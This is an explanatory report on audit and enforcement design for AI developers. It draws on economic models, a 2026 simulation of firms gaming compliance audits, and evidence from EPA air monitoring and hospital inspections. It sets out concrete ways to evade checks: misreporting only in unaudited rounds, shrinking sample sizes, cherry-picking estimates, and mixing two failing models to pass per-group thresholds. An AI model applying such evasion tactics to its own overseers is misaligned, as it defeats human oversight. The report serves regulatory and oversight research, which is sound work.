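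Both models assume that published scores are true. If developers could invent scores without risk, all of them would claim 100 and customers would ignore the claims. Enforcement against false statements therefore supports voluntary disclosure by making honest scores believable. Unravelling also requires an audience that agrees on which scores are good. A high score in hacking may worry a regulator but attract customers who want a capable model, so an outsider can't easily tell what a developer is hiding when it publishes nothing.

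### How enforcement can reduce candour

Legal risk adds to the cost of publishing. In the example for Verrecchia's model, if lawsuits over published results raise that cost from 10 points to 20, the lowest result developers will publish rises from 20 to 40, and twice as many developers publish nothing. A stricter regulator can therefore get more accurate statements but fewer of them.

Stronger enforcement can also discourage a developer from looking for problems. Suppose a developer can run an extra test for a dangerous capability. The engineering knowledge from the test is worth €4 million to the developer, and there is a 20% chance that the test finds a problem. Disclosing the problem would cost €50 million in delayed release. If enforcement is weak and concealment costs €5 million in expected fines, the developer runs the test and hides any bad result, because the expected cost is only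 €1 million (20% of €5 million). If enforcement is strong and concealment costs €100 million, the developer would have to disclose a bad result, which raises the expected cost to €10 million (20% of €50 million). That is more than the test is worth, so the developer doesn't run it.

The public doesn't learn of the problem in either case. Under weak enforcement, the developer at least knows about it, and its engineers might fix it. Under strong enforcement, nobody knows about it, no document exists for an auditor to find, and every statement the developer makes is true.

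The outcome depends on whether the law also penalises missing tests. In the example, the developer loses €6 million by testing and disclosing, so it will test if the expected penalty for skipping the test is at least that much. A 2% chance of detection is enough if the fine is €300 million, but even certain detection is not enough if the fine is capped at $1 million. Where a state law leaves testing to the developer's own framework, the developer can omit a test from the framework and then skip it without breaking any rule.

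Developers have a similar reason to write vague frameworks. A developer that promises a full set of tests every two weeks can fail 26 times a year, and an Illinois auditor will check each time, whereas a promise of "regular testing" is hard to break. A court can also find a claimed score of 12% false more easily than a claim that testing was extensive. Checking written promises more intensely therefore makes precise ones riskier, unless the law or an outside standard prescribes how precise they must be. California's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces this pressure, because it protects a developer that publishes an exact number and turns out to be honestly wrong.

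Threats may also affect people's motives. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental enforcement, cites research in which explicit threats and coercive inspections reduced compliance, apparently because managers who had wanted to obey the law came to treat compliance as a financial decision. In that research, the effect appears especially when the sums involved are small. Companies might behave differently when deciding what to disclose than when deciding whether to follow environmental rules. If the effect does carry over, the danger is greater with the American penalty ceilings than with the European one, since a company with $5 billion in revenue could easily treat $1 million as a fee.

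## Models and simulations of announced, periodic and random audits

Becker's condition uses a single detection probability, but for a developer that knows the audit calendar, the probability changes from month to month. If the auditor always comes in March, the probability is high in March and zero in April. An auditor who might come at any time can produce the same average probability over the year but very different behaviour. Economists have worked out when a regulator does better to hide its audit dates and when to publish them. A 2026 simulation tests several audit calendars against firms that try to exploit them.

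### One audit in twelve months

Suppose a developer has promised to keep a strict filter on its model all year, and the filter costs it €1 million a month in lost customers. An auditor visits once a year and sees only how the filter is set during the visit, because no system records the earlier settings. A developer caught with a loose filter pays €24 million.

If the developer knows the audit is in March, it tightens the filter that month and loosens it for the other eleven. It saves €11 million and never pays a fine, so a larger fine would not change its behavior.

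Now suppose the auditor picks one month at random at the start of the year and keeps it secret. In January the chance of a visit is 1 in 12, so a loose filter carries an expected fine of €2 million and saves only €1 million, and the developer keeps the filter strict. If the auditor doesn't come in January, the chance rises to 1 in 11 in February and keeps rising until the visit. After that, the developer knows it won't be audited again until the new year, so it loosens the filter. On average the filter is strict for 6.5 months and loose for 5.5.

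The auditor can close this gap by drawing lots every month, with a 1 in 12 chance of an audit each time, regardless of when the last one was. There is still one audit a year on average, but a loose filter now carries an expected fine of €2 million every month, including the month after an audit, so the developer keeps the filter strict all year. However, about 35% of years pass without an audit, while others have two or more. Illinois requires an audit every year, so random audits could only supplement the required one.

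With a fine of €4.5 million, the ranking of the three calendars reverses:

| Audit calendar | Strict months, €24 million fine | Strict months, €4.5 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| Known month | 1 | 1 |
| One secret month each year | 6.5 on average | 0.8 on average |
| 1 in 12 chance every month | 12 | 0 |

A constant chance of 1 in 12 now produces an expected fine of €375,000, which is less than the €1 million saving, so the developer never tightens the filter. If the audit instead falls in one secret month, the developer waits until September to comply. If the auditor has not come by then, the chance of a visit that month is 1 in 4 and the expected fine is €1.1 million. An audit announced for March at least makes the developer comply in that month.

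Keeping the audit date secret does not add deterrence when conduct leaves a lasting trace, like the false compute figure in the earlier examples. The date affects only how long the false figure stands. While the chip records exist, an audit in any later month has the same 50% chance of finding the undercount, so the expected fine is €150 million, against a gain of €30 million, whether or not the provider knows the date.

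This holds as long as the records survive. If the provider deletes its logs after six months, a March audit can't detect an undercount from the previous April, so a provider that plans one will train in April. If there is instead a 1 in 12 chance of an audit each month, an auditor has about a 41% chance of arriving before the deletion. The chance of discovery is then at least 20%, and the expected fine is at least €60 million, twice the gain. Requiring developers to keep their records for more than a year would also deter the undercount, even if audit dates were announced.

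### When announcing a check deters more

The reversal in the table is a version of a result in Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006). He studied whether schools should tell pupils what will be in an exam, using police on a road as an analogy. The 2004 working paper, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, models a city with Z miles of road and G officers, each of whom can watch one mile. A driver gains V from speeding on a mile and pays a fine K if an officer is there.

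If the city keeps the officers' positions secret, the expected fine on each mile is K × G/Z. Drivers speed everywhere if that is less than V, and nowhere if it is more. If the city announces the positions, drivers slow down on the G patrolled miles, as long as K is larger than V, and speed on all the others. Announcing therefore deters more when

K × G/Z < V < K

If ten officers each cover one mile of a 100-mile road and the fine is €200, keeping their locations secret makes the expected fine €20 a mile. Drivers who gain €30 a mile from speeding will then speed on all 100 miles, but on only 90 if the locations are announced. Drivers who gain €10 a mile will obey the limit everywhere under secrecy, but would speed on 90 miles after an announcement. Lazear's real example is the California Highway Patrol, which announced on television before the 4 July weekend of 2004 that it would look for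 drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80.

Not everyone gains the same amount from breaking a rule, so Lazear also let V vary. In his numerical example, an examiner can test 10 items out of 100, and the penalty for not knowing an item is half as large as the effort of learning the hardest one. If hard items are the most common, his numbers imply that students learn 2.5 items when the examiner announces the questions and 0.25 when they are secret. If easy items are the most common, students learn 7.5 items after an announcement and 9.75 under secrecy. For some distributions in between, the examiner does best to announce which part of the syllabus the test will cover but keep the questions secret.

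A regulator of AI developers could apply this to subjects as well as dates. If it has too few staff to deter violations of every promise in a developer's framework, it can announce that it will certainly examine the tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons, and give up on the rest for that year. This still requires V < K. If a developer gains more from a violation than the maximum fine, as can easily happen under a $1 million ceiling, neither secret nor announced audits will deter it.

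In Lazear's tax example, deterrence also conflicts with revenue. When auditors are scarce, a tax authority that announces which deductions it will check gets honest reports on those deductions and collects no fines. If it keeps its choice secret, taxpayers cheat on everything, and the fines from the few it catches bring in more money. A regulator judged by the fines it collects would therefore choose secrecy even where an announcement would prevent more violations.

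*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) studies police who deliberately treat similar people differently. In an example with 100 citizens, half would never commit a crime and half would unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people and can't tell the two types apart. If they choose at random, everyone faces a 50% chance of being checked and the crime-prone half offends, so the crime rate is 50%. If the police instead announce that they will check all 50 brown-eyed citizens and nobody else, only the crime-prone half of the blue-eyed group offends. The crime rate drops to 25%, even though eye colour has nothing to do with crime.

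In the general model, citizens follow Becker's condition, but each has a different gain from an offence. The police know how these gains are distributed, but not each person's gain. They commit to how intensively they will check each group and announce it to the groups. Eeckhout and his co-authors prove that the police generally need no more than two groups, one with more checks and one with fewer.

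Whether two groups are better than one depends on how crime responds to extra checks. If each additional check deters less than the previous one, the police should spread their checks evenly. If checks deter almost no crime until they reach some level, the police should concentrate them on one group until it is above that level.

In the inspection example from the previous section, a provider reports honestly only if its chance of an audit is at least 20%. Suppose the AI Office supervises 20 providers and can audit two a year. If all 20 are equally likely to be audited, each faces a 10% chance and they all misreport. If the Office publicly names nine providers and audits two of them at random, each of the nine faces a 22% chance and reports honestly, but the other eleven still misreport.

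Crackdowns become more attractive when the regulator is limited by its capacity to process violations rather than its capacity to look for them. A group that expects frequent checks commits few offences, so checking it produces little casework. This could well apply to a small AI office that can send many requests for information but fight only a few legal cases at once.

The argument depends on people being unable to leave the group that the police have targeted. Nobody can change their eye colour, but a developer can postpone a hurried release until after an announced month, in which case the announcement only delays the violation. A year-long crackdown on named companies is harder to avoid in this way than a crackdown in named months.

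Eeckhout and colleagues applied the model to speed checks in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders between 2000 and 2003. The police announced which section of motorway they would watch and during which six-hour window, but not the direction of traffic or the exact place and time. On one of the two main motorways, a driver's chance of passing an active radar was roughly 25 to 30% during an announced check and 1 to 2% otherwise. Drivers had little reason to avoid the announced sections, since slowing down added about three minutes to the trip and the alternative was a country road with traffic lights.

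The raw counts support deterrence in three of the four years. In 2002, 3.2% of vehicles that passed the radar in announced checks got a ticket, compared with 4.2% in unannounced ones. In the first half of 2003, the rate was higher in announced checks, at 1.8% compared with 1.2%. Unlike the paper's estimates, these percentages are not adjusted for differences in road, season and time of day. The paper concludes that the value of the lives saved by slightly more enforcement was close to the cost of that enforcement.

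### Random inspections after a pause

Lazear and Eeckhout's group each study a single decision and consider only how to deter violations. A regulator that inspects the same firms for years also learns from every inspection, and may need that information to decide what to do about a dangerous product. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) derives the best inspection policy for a regulator that wants both to deter violations and to gather information.

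In the model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes from time to time. Effort makes high quality more likely, but nobody outside the firm can observe the effort. There are no fines, but the firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high. Inspections matter because they perfectly reveal the firm's current quality to the public, but each one costs money. The regulator commits to its policy in advance and wants the firm to make full effort at all times.

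The best policy divides firms into two lists. After the regulator inspects a firm, it puts the firm on the first list and gives it a "holiday", a fixed period without inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and moves the others to the second list, where it inspects at random and a firm's chance of inspection doesn't depend on how long it has waited. If the regulator cares only about effort, there is no holiday and all inspections are random. When information matters most and firms need little encouragement, the regulator inspects every firm at the end of its holiday, which is a periodic review.

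A constant chance of inspection is the cheapest way to keep up effort because, as in the filter example, the firm can never safely relax. The holiday from inspections is explained by how little the regulator would learn from inspecting again too soon. Suppose quality stays high 80% of the time under full effort, and chance events redraw it once a year on average. If an inspection finds high quality today, the regulator can be about 96% sure that quality is still high in three months and 87% sure after a year. The regulator would learn almost nothing from an inspection next week, which would cost as much as one next year.

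Firms work during the holiday only because quality lasts. With one redraw a year, an improvement made six months before an inspection has about a 61% chance of surviving until then. With one redraw a month, the chance is about 1 in 400, so a firm with six months of holiday ahead would have no reason to work yet. A safety team's experience or a well-built set of tests resembles the case with yearly redraws, and an auditor who returns every year can still reward it. If an engineer can change a filter in an afternoon, its quality is more like the monthly case, and the holiday would have to be very short or disappear.

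Varas and colleagues see the same pattern in existing practice. Restaurant inspectors come unannounced because a kitchen can clean up for a day, while American aircraft undergo checks at fixed intervals of flight hours because the main purpose is to find faults. The researchers expect that fines would shift the best policy toward scheduled reviews, because fines reduce the temptation to slack. The model would fit AI developers poorly if customers ignored published audit reports, because its firms make an effort only to protect their reputation.

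### A simulation of twelve reporting rounds

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a firm that files twelve reports. They took the number from the EU's Digital Services Act, under which very large online platforms report every six months, so the twelve rounds represent six years. In each round the firm reports a share between 0 and 1, which for an AI developer might be the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. The true share starts at 0.5 and drifts slightly from round to round. The firm also states how many cases its report is based on, normally 1,000.

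The auditor knows the true share in every round it audits and compares it with the report. It raises a flag when the gap is larger than chance could plausibly explain:

gap > 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the reported share and n the number of cases. The firm follows one of five strategies:

- *Delay*: it reports the true share from two rounds earlier.
- *Drift*: it adds 0.05 to the truth every time.
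- *Cherry-pick*: it makes five noisy estimates and reports the highest.
- *Attrition*: when the true share is below 0.40, it cuts the cases from 1,000 to 100 and adds 0.05.
- *Off-audit drift*: it reports honestly in the rounds it knows the auditor will check, and adds 0.05 in the others.

The auditor also has five policies. It can audit a single round, every third round, or four randomly chosen rounds that it publishes in advance. The fourth policy is to audit every third round and flag any report based on fewer than 500 cases. The fifth, called suspicion-escalation, is to start with two scheduled audits and check every later round once the auditor has seen a gap above 0.04.

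Burnat and Davidson ran each combination 30 times with different random seeds. The table gives the average number of rounds before a flag. For delay and cherry-pick, a run without a flag counts as 12 rounds. The attrition runs start from a true share of 0.30 so that the firm uses the strategy.

| Strategy | Single audit | Every third round | Four random rounds, published | Every third round, minimum 500 cases | Escalation |
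|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Drift | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Cherry-pick | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Attrition | never | never | never | 2.0 | never |
| Off-audit drift | never | never | never | never | never |

The bottom row is true by construction, since audits find no gap when a firm is honest in every audited round. Random dates do not help if the auditor publishes them. Escalation does slightly worse than auditing every third round. It begins with two audits instead of four, and because both find an honest report, the auditor never adds more. The firm therefore misreports in ten rounds instead of eight.

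When the four random dates were kept private, the firm could no longer use off-audit drift, so two substitutes were tested. The first was plain drift in every round, which the auditor caught in all 30 runs, after 1.3 rounds on average. The second was to guess four audit dates, report honestly on those and overstate the rest. The auditor caught this in all 30 runs too, after 2.1 rounds on average. The firm is unlikely to guess all four dates correctly, because only 1 of the 495 possible sets of four rounds matches the real one. Total overstatement in unaudited rounds, weighted by the number of cases, was still lower with guessing (257) than with plain drift (400), largely because the firm was honest more often.

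In this simulation, an audit covers only the round in which it takes place. The simulation therefore models conduct that leaves no lasting trace, like the filter in the twelve-month example. An auditor who could check old reports against old records would find drift in unaudited rounds at the next visit, whether or not the schedule was public.

Attrition goes undetected for a different reason, which is that the auditor's margin for chance is wider when there are fewer cases. With 1,000 cases and a reported share near 0.5, the margin is about 0.031, so a gap of 0.05 is too large to attribute to chance. With 100 cases, the margin is about 0.098, and the same gap could be chance. More frequent audits don't help, because every audit uses the same wide margin. Under escalation, the auditor notices the gap of 0.05, becomes suspicious and checks all the remaining rounds, but still can't call any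 single report false.

The minimum of 500 cases catches attrition at the first audit because it doesn't depend on the gap. A firm that met the minimum exactly would gain little, since the margin at 500 cases is about 0.044 and a gap of 0.05 would exceed it. But a report based on 100 cases fails even if it is accurate, so an honest developer that tests a rare and dangerous skill on a few dozen expert-written tasks could fail too.

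In the simulation, the auditor judges each round alone, but an auditor could instead pool the evidence across rounds. Twelve audited rounds of 100 cases contain 1,200 cases, for which the margin is about 0.028, so a steady overstatement of 0.05 would become visible. Frequent audits would then help make up for small samples.

More frequent audits also flag more honest developers by mistake if the standard of proof stays the same. In simulations of an honest firm whose reports contained ordinary sampling error, the auditor wrongly flagged about 5% of single reports. With four audits, it flagged between 16.5% and 19.5% of honest firms at least once. A stricter standard of proof cut this to 6.5% or less, but with audits every third round, it took 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7 to catch a cherry-picking firm.

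All the data are synthetic, and Burnat and Davidson chose several values, including the overstatement of 0.05 and the drop to 100 cases, to bring out the effects they wanted to study. The simulated firms have no payoffs. They don't weigh a fine against a gain or worry about their reputation, and a flagged firm carries on as before. Burnat and Davidson therefore make no claim about how often real firms use any of these strategies. The simulation can show which combinations of audit calendar and evidence rule a firm could exploit if it tried.

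### When developers respond to what the auditor can see

Auditors can have better information about some subjects than others, just as they can about some dates. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, a second paper by Burnat and Davidson (2026), models a developer that knows which harms the auditor measures poorly. In the model, privacy protection makes those measurements less accurate. An audit may rely on records about real people, for instance to check whether a hiring system wrongly rejects one group more than another. *Differential privacy* protects those people by adding random noise to each published statistic, which limits what anyone can infer about a single record. More noise gives more privacy but makes the audit less accurate. The auditor has a fixed privacy budget to divide among the statistics and limited capacity to follow up on the results.

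The auditor announces both divisions, and the developer then chooses how much effort to put into reducing each harm. The developer minimises the harm that the auditor is likely to notice plus the cost of its own effort, rather than harm itself, so it works more on the harms that the auditor sees well.

One of their worked examples has three harms of equal size, but the first matters three times as much to society as each of the others. If the auditor treats all three alike, the developer reduces each from 1 to about 0.84. If the auditor gives the first harm 60% of its follow-up capacity and 80% of its privacy budget, the developer reduces that harm to 0.69 and the others only to 0.95. Total harm is then slightly higher than under equal treatment (2.59 rather than 2.51), but harm weighted by importance is lower (3.97 rather than 4.19). The auditor gains only because it directs the developer's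 attention to the harm that matters most, much as Lazear's examiner does by announcing the questions.

Looking hardest where harm is greatest is not always best, because the best allocation of the privacy budget also depends on how much accuracy each extra unit adds and on how the developer reacts. In Burnat and Davidson's simulations, a method that anticipates this reaction reduced their measure of poorly observed harm by 20 to 44% compared with an even split when some harms mattered more than others, and by 5 to 14% when all mattered equally. These figures exclude the tightest privacy budget, at which the policies performed about the same. The model covers a single audit. The simulations assume that developers respond exactly as predicted, and Burnat and Davidson leave open whether real developers do.

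A developer may also respond by changing what it submits to the test. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which the regulator can observe only an AI model's answers, and each provider decides whether entering is worth the fee, given how its product is likely to perform. The regulator aims to design the rewards so that every compliant provider enters and every non-compliant one stays out. Apart from a technical condition, this is possible only if any random mixture of non-compliant products also counts as non-compliant.

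Some sensible rules don't meet that requirement. Suppose a system must be at least 70% accurate for each of two groups of users. One model scores 95% for the first group and 55% for the second, and another scores the reverse. Both models fail. A provider that sends each request to one of the two at random scores 75% for both groups and passes, although it has improved neither model. If the regulator tightens the rule enough to exclude such mixtures, it also excludes some providers that comply. Singh and colleagues note that the problem tends to appear when a provider must pass several tests at once, even if each test would work well alone. The checklists in AI developers' safety frameworks combine tests in this way.

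## Natural experiments with known inspection days in pollution control and hospitals

The firms that Burnat and Davidson simulated exploited the audit calendar because they were programmed to. It is hard to find out whether real organisations do the same, because a regulator's records don't cover the days when nobody was checking. Researchers need a separate measurement for those days, and inspection dates unrelated to how the organisation was behaving. If inspectors come in response to complaints, for instance, inspected days may look worse because something had already gone wrong. When an outside rule sets the dates, economists can treat this as a *natural experiment*, in which circumstances rather than researchers determine the timing of inspections.

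### One monitored day in six

The US Clean Air Act limits particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in outdoor air. The EPA uses ground monitors to decide whether each county meets the limits. If a county fails, its factories face stricter permits and more frequent inspections, and its state can lose federal approval for road projects. Many monitors collect particles on a filter, which a technician has to fetch and a laboratory analyse. In 1993, the EPA estimated that a site cost about $41,000 a year to run every day and $21,000 to run every sixth day. To save money, it let hundreds of sites run every sixth day, and at the end of each year it published the next year's dates on its website.

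Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days using data from a NASA satellite that passes over the United States at about 10:30 each morning. The satellite's instrument records how much sunlight the particles in the air scatter and absorb, in squares of 10 by 10 kilometres, whether or not the monitor below is running.

Between 2001 and 2013, pollution around 1,193 sites was on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. It stayed level through the five unmonitored days between measurements, dropped on the monitored day and rose again the next day. The drop was about as large as the usual difference in pollution between weekdays and weekends.

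Almost nothing else follows a six-day cycle, so the weather can't explain the gap. Neither can the working week, because if one monitored day falls on a Monday, the next falls on a Sunday. Zou also found no gap where nobody had a reason to exploit the calendar, either around sites that measured every day or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants without a legal limit. At 490 sites that eventually closed, the gap was about 2.1% while they operated and disappeared after they closed.

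Polluters could have produced the gap by moving work from monitored days to other days, or by cutting back for one day without making up for it. After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days it would have measured and hardly changed on the others. These estimates are less precise than the estimate of the gap, but they suggest that polluters cut back temporarily rather than moving work to other days. Pollution on unmonitored days was therefore probably close to what it would have been without any monitoring.

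The gap averaged 1.6% but varied widely. It exceeded 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time, and there was no gap when the level had been far below the limit. Suppose a county near the limit has 14.6 micrograms on monitored days and 7% more on all other days. Its official average is 14.6, which is within the limit, although its true average is about 15.5. With a gap of 1.6%, the official average would be only 1.3% too low, and few counties are close enough to the limit for that to matter. If AI developers behave similarly, most window dressing will occur at companies close to a limit, and an average across the industry will make the problem look minor.

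A county passes or fails on the combined pollution of all its factories, so a single factory gains little by cutting back alone. Factories also don't usually have last month's readings, while local governments have them and suffer if the county fails. To test whether local governments helped cut pollution on monitored days, Zou examined the air quality warnings that local agencies issue when they expect bad air, which ask residents to drive less and save energy. In data from 346 cities and other areas between 2004 and 2013, about 1% of days had a new warning. New warnings were 0.108 percentage points more likely on monitored days, a relative increase of about 10%. Zou estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced about 100 of 6,232 warnings.

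A hundred warnings in ten years are too few to explain a gap that appears across the country. Residents breathe the air on all six days, so officials had no health reason to favor the monitored one. The pattern is hard to explain unless some officials planned around the monitoring schedule.

Large gaps were also more common in counties where wood-product manufacturing or mining employs many people. Wood-product plants run at only about 60% of capacity, so they can probably postpone a day's work at little cost. Postponing work would be very costly for coal power plants, which often run around the clock.

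Zou's main result is that polluters behaved differently on the measured days, much as banks can shrink their balance sheets for a reporting date. Nothing in it suggests that the readings were false, but the EPA treated those days as typical of the year.

### The Inspector General's review

In September 2025, the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, published its own study of the monitoring schedules, *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring*. Investigators used a data set that combines satellite images, weather data and ground readings to estimate daily fine-particle levels for each square kilometre. They compared levels on days when a monitoring site was on with levels on days when it was off.

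One analysis tested 877 sites separately, using data from 2016 to 2020. Of the 423 sites that ran intermittently, 151 (35.7%) had significantly worse air on average when they were off, and 17 had significantly better air. Of the 609 sites that ran daily, 22 had worse air when they were off and 24 had better air. Some sites changed schedule and count in both groups. The significance threshold was strict enough that chance alone should have produced hardly any of these results. With the usual, looser threshold, the share of intermittent sites with worse air rises to 54%.

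A second analysis pooled the data from 1,187 sites between 2014 and 2020. The table compares its results with Zou's satellite-based results. The percentages show how much higher pollution was on days without a reading.

| Monitoring schedule | Satellite data, 2001–2013 | Combined data, 2014–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Every sixth day | 1.6% | Inconclusive |
| Every third day | Under 0.3%, not statistically significant | About 9% |
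| Every day | No gap on the six-day cycle | About 4% when a site was out of action |

The two sets of results differ on three-day sites. Zou found a gap at six-day sites but almost none on average at three-day sites, although he found one at three-day sites far from any daily monitor. He took this weak average response as a sign that more frequent monitoring reduces gaming. But the EPA Office of Inspector General found its largest gap at three-day sites.

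The studies covered different years and classified sites differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Zou counted a site as six-day if any of its monitors followed that schedule, while the investigators used the schedule of the monitor that ran most often. He also included monitors for coarser particles.

The pooled analysis is also weaker than Zou's. Its only explanatory variable was whether a site's monitor was on or off, so it did not adjust for season, weather or location. If monitors in dirty places break down more often, the pooled data will show a gap even if nobody changed their behaviour. The data set's pollution estimates also draw on ground monitors, so their quality may differ between days with and without a reading. The analysis did not exclude wildfires either. At one site in California, pollution was on average 13.49 micrograms per cubic metre higher when the monitor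 was off. That difference is larger than the current annual limit of 9, and smoke during an outage could explain it at least as well as factories adjusting their shifts.

The investigators acknowledge most of these limits in an appendix. They also report that at three-day sites, whether the monitor was on or off accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation in pollution. The site-by-site results avoid the location problem by comparing each site with itself, but they too leave out season and weather.

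Neither analysis can show intent, and the EPA Office of Inspector General says its results do not indicate malicious behaviour at any specific site. The same gap could appear because a factory timed its emissions, an official switched off a monitor, or a pump failed in a smoky week. To tell these causes apart, an investigator would need evidence such as shift plans, maintenance records or messages.

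The review describes one allegation of deliberate conduct. In 2017, Texas regulators gave a company nearly live readings from an air monitor, at five-minute intervals. According to a national news organisation, the company used them to adjust its emissions so that a nearby monitor would record less pollution. Oklahoma gave the company similar access and withdrew it after receiving an allegation of this kind. If the allegation is true, the company didn't need to know the monitoring schedule, because it could watch the readings as they came in.

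Of the 173 monitoring sites where the air was worse when monitors were off, 31 would go from meeting the annual limit to exceeding it if that difference were taken into account.

The EPA Office of Inspector General recommended that the EPA stop publishing the calendar and regularly screen its data for sites that may be missing pollution. The EPA agreed to both. It had already decided in December 2024 to give future calendars only to those who need them, and it promised a screening tool by 30 January 2026. But it also said its own analyses did not support the findings. The investigators said the EPA never shared those analyses with them.

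Withholding the calendar may not achieve much. State and local agencies would still receive it, and Zou's evidence on warnings suggests that local governments are the ones acting on it. Anyone who learns one monitoring date can also count forward to the rest, as long as sites run at regular intervals.

The 4% gap at daily sites needs a different explanation. These sites are supposed to run every day, so polluters can't plan around scheduled gaps in monitoring. If the sites miss dirty days more often than clean ones, the reason must be the timing of their outages.

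### Monitors that stop before bad air

State and local agencies run the monitors, often forecast the pollution, and bear the consequences if a county fails. The EPA generally allows each monitor to miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings in a quarter, and it ignores the missing days when it calculates averages.

Suppose a county has 80 days at 13 micrograms and 10 days at 40 in a 90-day quarter. The average is 16, above the old limit of 15. If the monitor is off on the 10 worst days, the recorded average is 13, and the monitor has still delivered 89% of its readings. The county appears to meet the limit even though the agency has not falsified anything.

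Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for this pattern, starting with a pollution monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City. In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes leading to the nearby George Washington Bridge for five days in political revenge, causing enormous traffic jams. Around the same time, the monitor recorded nothing for 13 days, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA investigated and blamed faulty equipment.

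A single breakdown proves little, so Mu and colleagues examined the monitor's record around 21 air quality warnings between 2007 and 2014. The monitor normally delivered readings on 88% of days, but the share was 10 percentage points lower in the seven days around a warning. The largest drop, of almost 29 points, came on the day of the warning and the day before. To test how easily chance could produce this, they moved the warnings to random dates 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of these random sets of dates gave a difference as large as the real one.

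They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. About 159 of them, or 11.7%, changed significantly around warnings, compared with about 68 expected by chance. The excess came from monitors that missed more days around warnings, as would be expected if agencies were shutting them down deliberately. Some of the 159 are still probably false alarms, so regulators can use the test to decide where to investigate, but not to prove wrongdoing by any one agency.

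Fourteen metropolitan areas contained 60% of the suspicious monitors, and in the Phoenix area the test flagged 23 of 86 monitors. Monitors in counties that had failed the federal limits were also considerably more likely to be suspicious, even compared with other monitors in the same state. Both patterns suggest that local agencies and their incentives play a part.

Bad weather might explain the missing readings if it both traps pollution and damages equipment. Mu and colleagues trained several machine-learning models to predict missing days from the weather, and none did better than guessing that every monitor was working. Most monitors also ran as usual around warnings, although they faced the same kinds of weather.

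EPA officials offered a more innocent explanation, that agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a period of high pollution. This could explain why readings start to go missing a few days before a warning takes effect. But a monitor just back from maintenance should be working when the warning begins, and the Jersey City monitor failed most often at that point.

The official record understates pollution, whatever the motive for the missing readings. Mu and colleagues used nearby monitors to estimate the readings missing from the suspicious monitors. They estimated that fine particles exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic meter on about 23% of the missing days and the daily limit of 35 on 2.7%.

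Unlike the polluters who cut back on monitored days, the agencies changed only their reports, by omitting air quality readings. An AI developer could do much the same by postponing a test it expects to go badly until after its report is due.

### Inspectors in the building

Unlike air monitors, auditors question people in person, and people may behave differently while an auditor is there even if they had no time to prepare. Researchers can measure this effect in American hospitals. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits them, sends inspectors for about a week every 18 to 36 months without announcing the date.

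Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys*, studied inspections at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, using admissions under Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. For each inspection, they compared deaths within 30 days among patients admitted that week with those among patients admitted in the three weeks before and the three weeks after.

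Of 244,787 patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died, compared with 7.21% of about 1.46 million patients admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the reduction was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), which corresponds to about 290 fewer deaths (roughly 25 to 540). At major teaching hospitals, the adjusted reduction was 0.38 points. Mortality rose again after the inspectors left.

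The number of admissions did not change significantly during inspections, and patients admitted then were similar to other patients in their characteristics, reasons for admission and procedures. This is evidence against the most obvious rival explanation, that hospitals treated healthier patients during inspections, for instance by postponing risky admissions. Chance is harder to rule out because the confidence interval almost reaches zero. But when Barnett and colleagues assigned random inspection dates to the hospitals 1,000 times, the real reduction was larger than 99.5% of the resulting changes.

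It is less clear what the hospitals did differently. The study found no significant change in the rate of a common hospital infection, in deaths after cardiac arrest or in standard measures of patient safety. According to Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, the researchers suspect that staff paid closer attention, but say further work is needed to find out which behaviour changed.

These results concern hospitals' conduct rather than their reporting, since the outcome is whether patients survived. But they don't show that hospitals prepared for an inspection date, because the hospitals didn't know it. If hospitals had started to improve before the inspectors came, the comparison with the preceding weeks would have understated the effect.

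The finding suggests that AI auditors who work on a developer's premises should be cautious about relying on surprise visits. Keeping the date secret can prevent preparation, but it doesn't make the week of the visit typical. An engineer who knows that an auditor is in the next room may follow the safety framework more carefully than usual. Records from earlier weeks would not have this problem.

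### Unannounced but easy to predict

Inspectors visit American nursing homes unannounced, but staff can easily guess when they will come because inspections usually take place once a year (Gandhi et al., 2026). In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025) used detailed records of staffing, care and patients' health to follow nursing homes from one inspection to the next.

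The homes reduced their effort after an inspection, when another was unlikely to follow soon, and increased it again as the next one approached. Patients' survival followed the same pattern. The rise in effort is evidence of anticipation because, unlike the drop in hospital deaths, it began before the inspectors arrived. The decline after each inspection also matches the filter example with one secret audit each year, where the developer relaxed after the visit.

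Nursing homes may also change which patients they house. Chen and Dillender's *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* found that around inspections, homes employed more and better staff but also admitted fewer people and temporarily discharged more. Some of the change in survival could therefore come from a different mix of patients, unless the comparison adjusts for it. The extra staffing is more direct evidence of effort. Nearly all of these responses ended as soon as the inspection did.

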